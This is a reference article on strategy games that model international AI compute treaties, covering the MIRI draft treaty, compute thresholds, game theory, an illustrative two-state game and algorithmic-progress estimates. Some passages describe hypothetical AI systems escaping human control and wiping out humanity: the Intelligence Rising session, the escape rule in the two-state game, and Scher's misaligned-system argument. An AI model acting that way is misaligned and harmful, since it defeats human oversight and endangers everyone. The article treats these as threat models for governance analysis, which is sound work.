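# Strategy games about international AI treaties and compute limits: what they teach, what they reveal and where they mislead

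## Compute treaties and the games that model them

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train artificial intelligence (AI). No such treaty exists, but researchers, teachers and officials use games to explore how one might work. Participants play governments or companies with money, chips and rivals, and see whether they can agree on limits and hold one another to them. Some organisers want to teach, others want to explore how a crisis could unfold, and a few want experimental data. Sceptics argue that a game's results only reflect what its designer built into it.

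TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one such session in Paris, where twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played *Intelligence Rising*, a game about AI and geopolitics. Both teams wanted to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does almost any task better than a person. In the game's 2026, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, told the players that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home of the most advanced chip factories. He also said that the world might stand a chance if the teams found a way to collaborate, but they did not. In the game's 2027, one team released a model without knowing whether it was safe, and it escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

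### Who decides, and who says what happens next

The players in Paris chose the export ban, and the moderator decided how it affected Taiwan. Deciding the result of an action is called adjudication, and it can rely on fixed rules, dice, a computer model or a person's judgement. A "serious game" is any game built mainly to teach, explore or study a real problem, with entertainment secondary. Formats of serious games differ in who makes the decisions and in how adjudication works.

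| Format | Who decides | How adjudication works |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | A group in assigned roles, talking through a scenario as it unfolds | The facilitator, who runs the session, rules by judgement, often with a prepared script |
| Wargame | Opposing players or teams, each reacting to the other's moves | Fixed rules, dice, an umpire's judgement, or a mix |
| Megagame | Dozens of players in many teams, with several negotiations going on at once | A team of umpires, each covering one part of the game, with fixed rules for routine actions |
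| Computer simulation | Programmed agents, or a user who sets the starting values | The model's equations or code |

These types of game overlap. *Intelligence Rising* has opposing teams and a technology tree (a chart of which breakthroughs make others possible), as a wargame might, but the moderator decides much of what happens, as in a tabletop exercise. In other hybrids, people make the choices and a computer model calculates the consequences. Anyone who hears that "the treaty collapsed in the game" should therefore ask whether the players broke it or an umpire ruled that it had failed. Organisers usually address such questions in the debrief, a discussion after play in which players compare the game with the real world.

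### Why regulators count computation

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, over and over, on specialised chips. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second, and the two are related simply:

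total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

A rule about training compute indirectly limits how many chips someone may run and for how long. Much of its appeal is that inspectors can count chips, whereas algorithms spread as easily as any other idea. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on a proposed treaty, Scher (2025) pointed out that AI chips are specialised and expensive and that very few firms make them. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates key components, and ASML builds machines that the fabrication depends on. Scher guessed that about three factories in the world make all the main processors, though he called this speculative. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as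 much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town.

Compute is still only a proxy for what regulators care about, which is what a model can do. Algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, so a fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year.

Legislators have still adopted training compute as a measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety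 incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold for developers with that much revenue and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

These are compute thresholds, which trigger duties when crossed. None of the three laws forbids a training run because of its size. A rule that did would be a compute cap, which is found only in proposals.

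### The MIRI draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, think that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty article by article, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version under the same title at a conference in 2026.

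The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU imposes extra duties and a hundredth of the American thresholds. The cap is deliberately below existing practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By then, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the cap, and many can't be recalled because they are freely available for download. The draft instead bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are allowed under supervision. The developer must hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

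The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. They limited compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They call their numbers best guesses.

The treaty also requires every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. States have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They must update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Broken chips count as working until someone certifies their destruction.

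The figure of 16 follows from the formula above. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴. A cheat with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore cross the monitoring threshold unnoticed in about a week. By the same arithmetic, some 390 chips would reach the cap in a month, so the treaty depends on finding clusters that are small by industry standards. MIRI writes in its commentary that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that 1,000 is unclear, and that the search may become quite hard below 100.

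The draft treaty requires new chips to be monitored from the factory onward and halts production wherever monitoring is not possible. States outside the treaty can expect to be refused AI chips, which gives them a reason to join. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, since such research could let developers train more capable AI without exceeding a compute cap.

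The draft checks compliance through continuous on-site monitoring of declared clusters, each state's own intelligence services, asylum for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections of suspect sites. Past agreements give some support to this approach. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five arms-control and export-control arrangements and found that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process, failed to detect a secret Soviet programme that defectors later exposed. Agreed inspections can also stop, as they did in 2022 when Russia halted those under the New START nuclear treaty.

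A weakness of the inspection rule in the MIRI draft is that, as written, it lets the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory, though the other could still monitor it with spies and satellites. A state must open a suspect site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the Executive Council, whose initial members are those two countries, has agreed by consensus. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same compute caps but a council of 15 states that could order an inspection by majority vote. A game modeled on "the MIRI treaty" would therefore play quite differently depending on which version the designer used.

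Enforcement begins with a complaint, which the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer. The Council may then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions" against members and non-members alike, including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Other parties promise not to retaliate. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it must give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment as it leaves.

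Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this agreement does not exist. They write that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement in stages.

### Where talks stand in late 2026

The United States and China have begun some confidence-building. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general and is unrelated to MIRI's definition. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out plans for the two sides to exchange methods for testing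 advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access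 to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

The two governments have a dialogue, a planned alert channel and an understanding about military decisions. There is no binding treaty on training compute, and neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a cap, a shared chip register or inspections. The governments often discuss chips, but as something one side withholds from the other. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

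### Two ways to score a race

The American and Chinese governments both say they are concerned about AI, but neither has offered to limit its own training. Whether this is surprising depends on what each would gain by racing. Game theorists model such situations with payoff tables. In the two below, each state either restrains its AI training or races, and each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are illustrative.

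**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Assurance game**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China holds back, racing gets the United States 5 instead of 3, and if China races, racing gets it 1 instead of 0. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 3 each.

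In the assurance game, racing against a restrained rival yields a payoff of only 2. A state that expects restraint now prefers restraint too, while a state that expects a race still prefers to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. Suppose the United States believes that China will restrain itself with probability *p*. The expected payoff for the United States is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing, so restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half.

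The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 3*p* for restraint and 4*p* + 1 for racing, so racing has the higher payoff at every value of *p*. Inspectors can sustain a treaty in an assurance game by reassuring each side about the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the treaty must also penalize racing, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by racing. An expected penalty of more than 2 for racing against a restrained rival reduces that payoff from 5 to less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and a penalty of exactly 3 turns the first table into the second.

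People who disagree about AI tend to disagree about which table applies. Scher argues that superintelligence is "self-destructive" in a way that nuclear weapons are not, because a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill its builders along with everyone else. On that view, winning the race has little or negative value, so the 5 is too high. Both teams in Paris played as though the 5 were correct, because they believed that reaching superintelligence first would bring them unimaginable power. Bessent also saw value in staying ahead, telling CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anyone who designs a game about a compute treaty has to assign a value to winning the race before play begins, either explicitly in the scoring or implicitly in the moderator's judgement.

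## How a compute cap becomes rules of play

A compute cap like 10²⁴ means little to players. To make it playable, a designer has to turn it into something they can spend, hide or run out of, which in practice means chips and days.

### From FLOP to chips and days

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed in a 16-bit number format performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, a thousand chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft allows outside monitored sites, take about five years, or about two years in the faster low-precision format that MIRI uses.

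A limit on cluster size does not limit total compute, because a small cluster can run for longer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers capping how many chips can exchange data at high speed. It warns that developers could get round such a cap by using disconnected clusters or spreading the work over time, and recommends it only alongside a count of total compute.

The same arithmetic gives the breakout time, which is how long a state that leaves or breaks a treaty needs to reach the forbidden capability:

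breakout time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

A state with 100,000 stored chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about 29 days, while a state with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years. Both would take longer in practice because engineers must also connect and power the chips, prepare data and restart failed runs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if states decommissioned their chips and the factories that make them. It would instead leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, and rely on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning time. A game designer makes the same trade-off when deciding how many chips each state starts with.

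### A game for two states

The following game is an illustration written for this reference, and nobody has tested it on players. Two players govern North and South, and each keeps four tallies:

- **Chips.** Each state has 100,000 registered chips. Each player also draws a card, which may grant 1,000 more that the rival doesn't know about.
- **Capability.** A system trained on 10²⁴ FLOP with first-year methods scores 24.0, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1. Effective compute is the actual FLOP multiplied by any gain in algorithmic efficiency since the game began. Both states start at 24.0.
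- **Safety research.** This score is the highest capability that a state can reliably control. Both start at 25.0.
- **Trust.** Each state rates the other from 0 to 10, starting at 5. It can sign or renew a cap only if its trust is at least 3.

A turn lasts one year and has five steps:

1. **Negotiation.** The players try to agree on a cap and on inspections.
2. **Secret allocation.** Each player writes down what the state's chips will do. Every 10,000 chips that serve customers earn one point. Every 10,000 that do safety research add 0.1 to the safety score from the following year. Chips that train above the agreed cap do nothing else that year. A run at the cap takes so few chips that the game ignores them.
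3. **Training.** The facilitator works out the capability of each new system. Efficiency triples every year, which adds about 0.5 to the score of any run. If a system scores above its builder's safety score, the facilitator rolls a six-sided die. The system escapes control on a 1 if the gap is at most half a point, on a 1 or 2 if it is at most one point, and so on, with one more losing number for each further half point.
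4. **Inspection.** Each state searches the other for hidden chips. A roll of 4 or more finds a cluster of 1,000.
5. **Response.** A clean inspection raises the inspecting state's trust by 1, and a discovery lowers it by 4. The players may demand that the other side surrender chips, or they may leave the treaty.

After three years, the state with the more capable system earns 20 points, or the two states split the points if their systems are equally capable. If any system escapes control, the game ends and both states score zero.

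### Three years of play

South draws the card with the 1,000 hidden chips, and North draws a blank card. The states agree on a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and one inspection each per year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's chips: customers / safety | 60,000 / 40,000 | 60,000 / 40,000 | 0 / 0 |
| South's chips: customers / safety | 80,000 / 20,000 | 80,000 / 20,000 | 80,000 / 20,000 |
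| Capability from a run at the cap | 24.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| North's best system | 24.0 | 24.5 | 27.0 |
| South's best system | 24.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| North's safety score | 25.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| South's safety score | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Trust after inspection: North / South | 6 / 6 | 2 / 7 | no treaty |

In year 1, South leaves its hidden chips switched off. North's inspectors roll a 2 and miss them, so trust rises on both sides.

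In year 2, South runs the hidden chips all year. They perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twelve times the cap. Efficiency has tripled, so the run counts as 3.8 × 10²⁵ and the new system scores 25.6. South can control only systems that score up to 25.2, so a roll of 1 would end the game. The facilitator rolls a 4. North's inspectors then roll a 5 and find the cluster. South hands over the chips but keeps the model, and North's trust drops to 2.

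North can't renew the cap in year 3, and the treaty lapses. North puts all 100,000 chips into a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With methods nine times as efficient as in year 1, the system scores 27.0, which is 1.2 more than North can control. Half the numbers on the die would now end the game. The facilitator rolls a 5, so North collects the 20 points and wins 32 to 24.

A good debrief would compare that victory with North's other options. North had an even chance of 32 points or nothing, worth 16 on average. If it had kept its chips on customers and safety research, it would have finished with 18, provided South built nothing dangerous. A run of only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just inside North's safety limit, would also have overtaken South and scored 25.7. North's player might still have preferred the bigger run for fear that South was secretly planning one. But anyone who saw only the final score would conclude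 that breaking out is a good strategy.

Two of the rules also strongly shaped the outcome. The treaty ended because North's trust was 2 and the rules required 3, so the players never had the chance to repair it. Because a turn lasts a year and breakout takes 29 days, South could not respond until North had finished. To test whether early warning helps, a designer would need monthly turns or a rule that lets one state interrupt the other's training.

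### How better algorithms wear down a cap

If efficiency grows by a factor *r* each year, a fixed cap of *C* FLOP permits *C* × *r*ᵗ of effective compute after *t* years. To hold capability still, the parties must cut the cap to *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ. With *r* = 3, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP permits 27 times the effective compute after three years, so the parties would have to cut it to about 3.7 × 10²². In the two-state game, the cap stayed fixed, and a legal run in year 3 had nine times the effective compute of one in year 1. In year 4, a state that had neglected safety research could lose control of a legal system.

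The factor of three, which the MIRI draft also uses, comes from earlier work by Anson Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, then fitted the equation

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by *e* to the power of 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 6, each year. For the models with the best methods for their time, the figure was about 9.

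These estimates depend heavily on *k*. Taken separately, the three Llama families imply yearly gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also lacked the data to test whether efficiency improves equally fast at every scale of training, so they had to assume that it does.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least compute any developer had needed to reach each level of capability. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, and by a weighted average of about 60. The researcher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

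Applying each rate for three years to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP gives the following results. The last column uses the same chip speed as before.

| Yearly gain | Source | Effective compute under a fixed cap | Cap that holds capability still | Time one chip needs to reach that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | MIRI draft | 27× | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 2.9 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 216× | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 134 days |
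| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 729× | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 40 days |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 4,096× | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 days |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 216,000× | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3 hours |

At a rate of six times a year, the cap would have to fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training begins under the MIRI draft. At 60 times a year, a single chip could break the cap in an afternoon, which no inspectorate could police.

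There are good reasons to doubt the bottom row. MIRI's estimates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. In the comments on the full version of the post, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, said that such a wide spread made the method unreliable. He added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, but he agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites three estimates of roughly 3× or 4× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

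Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's post is about catching up, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute. Other estimates concern how quickly better methods improve the best models. Catching up matters more for a cap set below the compute developers already use. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly four times the proposed cap. Shah forecast that a year later someone would match its score with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the cap.

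Catching up would probably slow down under a treaty, though. Developers can train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation, but if nobody built new large models, they would eventually have nothing better to copy. The MIRI draft would also restrict research to reduce *r*. Reducing *r* this way may be harder than it sounds, because Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than new algorithms.

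Progress also comes in jumps. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The two-state game adds a steady 0.5 a year, so players can plan their cuts to the cap. A designer could instead include a "breakthrough" card that adds 0.9 at once, to test whether players had left themselves any margin.

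### The dispute over counting compute

Some researchers doubt that compute should appear in the rules at all. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. She points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also notes that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the rules leave loopholes by not saying exactly which operations count.

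Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, which tends to increase its capability and, in turn, its risk, but none of these links is reliable. They still defend using compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a developer who cuts it will usually end up with a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly spares small firms.

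Their defence covers less than a treaty would need. Heim and Koessler want to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, with tests of those models then determining most of the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, but under a cap it does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds as perhaps the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well, but partly on the grounds that mistakes do little harm. That is true of a registration rule, where a company caught by mistake fills in some unnecessary forms, but a cap that catches the wrong model stops everyone from using it. The two-state game leaves out this harm, since no player loses points when the cap forbids a harmless system.

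The MIRI drafters answer that testing the finished model is too late if the model is the danger. That argument is strong for anyone who thinks the next large run could be catastrophic, but much weaker for others. The technical literature can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree more about the risk than about compute as a proxy.

It is also not obvious how to keep a threshold up to date. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But better algorithms also let more and smaller developers reach any given capability, and a lower threshold would burden them all. A fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, combined with other measures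 of risk. That could work for reporting duties, but a cap set this way would rise whenever developers raced, which would defeat its purpose.

The biggest change since 2024 is that developers get much better answers by letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only the main training run. At the time, later refinement typically used about 1% as much compute, and they did not expect it to advance a model by several generations. OpenAI then released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study in late 2025 was a reasoning model.

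As a rule of thumb, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, equates each tenfold increase in run-time compute with about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, although laboratories keep pushing that point back, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. He suggests a two-part threshold that would also cover smaller models if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that it would be harder to apply.

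*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists run-time compute and distillation among the things current thresholds miss. The MIRI draft acknowledges the problem too, and describes its agreement as probably sufficient if states adopt it soon, but less so the longer they wait. If a model already existed that could do catastrophic harm given enough run-time compute, a treaty would have to control the use of chips as well as training.

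This matters for the two-state game, where chips that serve customers are harmless until a state breaks out. Ord's rule of thumb can be applied directly to the game's capability scale, where each tenfold increase in run-time compute would add 0.7. With 10,000 times the run-time compute, a legal system that scores 24.0 would reach 26.8 on suitable tasks, well above the level either state can control. If the game included this rule, players would have to negotiate over what registered chips are doing, and a state could break out without a training run.

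### One player with a budget, forty without

The AI Governance Strategy Builder, which Jack Stennett created and describes in *Playing At Saving the World*, is a single-player browser game. The player first sets how dangerous the world is by choosing an outlook named after a well-known figure in AI. The outlooks range from that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, to that of Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are overblown. The player then chooses how much money and political capital are available and spends them on a general strategy, institutions, laws and technical controls. One possible strategy is a global moratorium, which the player can back up with limits on model size and hardware.

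The program adds bonuses for policies that work well together and penalties for those that don't. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, playing the scenario out many times with different random numbers, and reports how often humanity survives. Stennett's own demonstration strategy had a 0% chance of success in the Yudkowsky world.

Players learn from the budget that a ban achieves little without institutions to enforce it, and that funding both leaves less for anything else. Advocates of a treaty can easily forget this. The game is also unusually explicit about its worldview, because it asks the player to choose how dangerous AI is on the first screen, while most games bury that assumption in the scoring.

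But *AI Governance Strategy Game* has no rival player. In its opening text, the player controls "global resources" and world leaders already accept how much is at stake. The player can therefore impose a moratorium by spending political capital, whereas in the two-state game a moratorium requires a rival's continuing agreement. One reader asked Stennett whether he had a system for deciding how much political capital each policy requires or had gone by "vibes". The same reader suggested separate scores for American, Chinese and European support, since a measure that pleases one government may alienate another. Stennett writes that the game doesn't really capture any of the real-world challenges that make AI governance so difficult. He built the first version with an AI coding tool, spent a few hours polishing it, and invited others to make something better.

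D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame* has the opposite strengths. About 40 people played a preview in Berkeley, California, taking the roles of AI companies, investors, the American and Chinese governments, the public and the AI itself. Over three rounds they made deals and announced actions, and Phoenix decided what happened. Players had no chips to count and no budgets. A company could release a new model just by announcing it, and China could launch a cyberattack the same way.

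A game designer who took part liked the idea but thought that the lack of limits spoiled it as a simulation. Players could not tell how much they were allowed to do in a turn, such as whether a company could build chip factories in the Texas desert and also do something else. The designer proposed that every action should use up some mix of five resources: fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. Phoenix had left such things out because he was preparing the game for a conference of AI executives and needed rules they could learn very quickly.

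The open format produced two events that players could not have caused with a fixed menu of policies or with the four tallies of the two-state game. The three people who played the public had little to do for two rounds and then tried to overthrow the American government. The United States and China also went to war early on. A real compute treaty would have to survive domestic revolts and wars over other matters. *The Endgame* can show how a promise holds up among forty people with different interests.

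The game can't show whether a compute cap would work, because nobody knew how much compute anyone had. If one company had promised to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP and another had accused it of cheating, there would have been no register to check or calculations to dispute. Phoenix would have had to decide on the spot whether a defector was one month or eight years from a dangerous system.

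## The case for games as teaching

A game can teach well even if it forecasts poorly. When North's player began the last training run in the two-state game, they had just caught a rival cheating and couldn't see what that rival was writing down. A reader who wasn't in that position may well call the run reckless. People who defend games as teaching think this experience is the point. They believe someone who has broken a treaty for what seemed like good reasons understands how treaties fail better than someone who has only read about it.

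Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, make a similar argument about climate change. Giving people more information has not brought public understanding into line with the science, they write, and people learn better by trying things out. But nobody can run experiments on the climate, and the effects of today's emissions will arrive too late for anyone to learn from them. That leaves simulation, which pilots, doctors and soldiers already use to practise for situations where learning on the job is too dangerous.

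This argument applies well to a compute treaty, because diplomats have no experience of keeping or breaking one. And if the MIRI drafters are right about superintelligence, nobody would survive a serious breach to learn from it.

### Arguments made out of rules

In *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, Bogost (2008) calls arguing through rules and processes "procedural rhetoric". A game designer shows how something works by building a small working model of it, where an essayist would describe it. Players discover the designer's claim by finding out what they can and can't do in the model.

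One of his examples is *The McDonald's Videogame*, a satire by the Italian art collective Molleindustria. The player runs the company's pastures, slaughterhouse, restaurant and head office. When grazing land runs short, the player can bribe a local governor for more or bulldoze rainforest. Growth hormones fatten the cattle faster but annoy health campaigners, and head office can respond by lobbying. The player finds that an honest company can't keep up with demand, without being told that fast food corrupts people.

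The two-state game contains such arguments too. A clean inspection raises trust by 1 and a discovery lowers it by 4, which amounts to a claim that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. Players who watch a treaty lapse after one bad inspection are likely to remember that claim, but it may be wrong. If the discovery had lowered trust by 2 instead of 4, North's trust would have been 4 after the second year, and the two states could have renewed the cap.

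Players can find this out in the debrief. A facilitator can change the number, replay the last year and ask which version looks more like real arms control. Otherwise, players may adopt the designer's opinion and think they reached it themselves.

Bogost raises this danger with *America's Army*, a shooting game that the US Army released in 2002 to attract recruits. Players who turn a weapon on the drill sergeant are jailed immediately, and those who follow the rules of engagement earn honour points. Bogost thinks the game conveys the army's values very effectively, but warns that players may need to question such values instead of absorbing them. Treaty games raise the same worry, since they too may persuade players instead of teaching them.

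The game designer Chris Crawford writes in a chapter on his website, Erasmatazz, that players who learn from a game get better at seeing its flaws, and that this is the best measure of the game's success. By that standard, a debrief has gone well if the players criticize the game's rules.

### *Balance of Power* and the price of backing down

Crawford's best-known attempt to teach through rules is *Balance of Power* (1985), a computer game about the Cold War. The player leads the United States or the Soviet Union, and the computer leads the other. They compete for prestige, which measures how much other countries like and respect each superpower, with more weight for countries with strong armies. The superpowers gain prestige by using money, weapons or troops to prop up friendly governments and undermine hostile ones.

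Either superpower can object to anything the other does. The one that acted must then either back down and lose prestige or stand firm. If it stands firm, the objector must either drop the matter, and lose prestige itself, or escalate. The two sides take turns like this until one gives way. After a few diplomatic exchanges, the dispute becomes a military crisis, which the game tracks with DefCon levels, the American scale of military alert on which lower numbers mean greater readiness for war. The risk of an accidental nuclear war is small at DefCon 3 and larger at DefCon 2, and at DefCon 1 the missiles launch and both sides lose.

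In Erasmatazz's *A Sample Expert-Level Game*, Crawford plays the American president and writes down his thoughts as he goes. He finds the Soviets arming rebels in the Philippines, an American ally, and asks them to stop. They politely decline. He challenges them in public, which puts 16 points of his prestige at risk, and they decline again. He presses once more, expecting them to give in, but they go to DefCon 4. He studies the wording of their reply, decides it sounds hesitant, and goes to DefCon 3. They back down, and he gains 17 points.

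Crawford misjudged when the other side would give way even though he wrote the program, which is good evidence for using games to teach. A textbook can explain that crises escalate because each side expects the other to retreat, but a player has to make that guess and face the consequences. Crawford went to DefCon 3 twice more in the same turn, over Thailand and Nicaragua, and decided afterwards that Nicaragua had not been worth the risk.

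In *Chris Crawford on Game Design*, Crawford (2003) writes that he had made money from wargames despite pacifist convictions dating back to the 1960s, and came to feel that he was doing wrong. He therefore set out to make an "unwar game", full of conflict but with no fighting. If the player starts a war, the game stops and displays the message "We do not reward failure", because Crawford thought that letting players fight the war would turn the worst outcome into more entertainment. A critic complains in *Chris Crawford's Games Sucked* that this removed all the fun, and prefers an earlier game, *Geopolitique 1990*, in which the player had to deal with the war.

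A student could also reasonably conclude from *Balance of Power* that brinkmanship works, though Crawford, its designer, may not have intended that lesson. Each crisis a player wins makes the computer more likely to back down in the next, so he advises picking the first quarrel where one's position is strongest and building on the momentum. He took a commanding lead himself with three trips to DefCon 3. However, he suspects that his aggression provoked the Soviets into invading Iran the following year, and he says that the best way to earn points is through small disputes that never become military.

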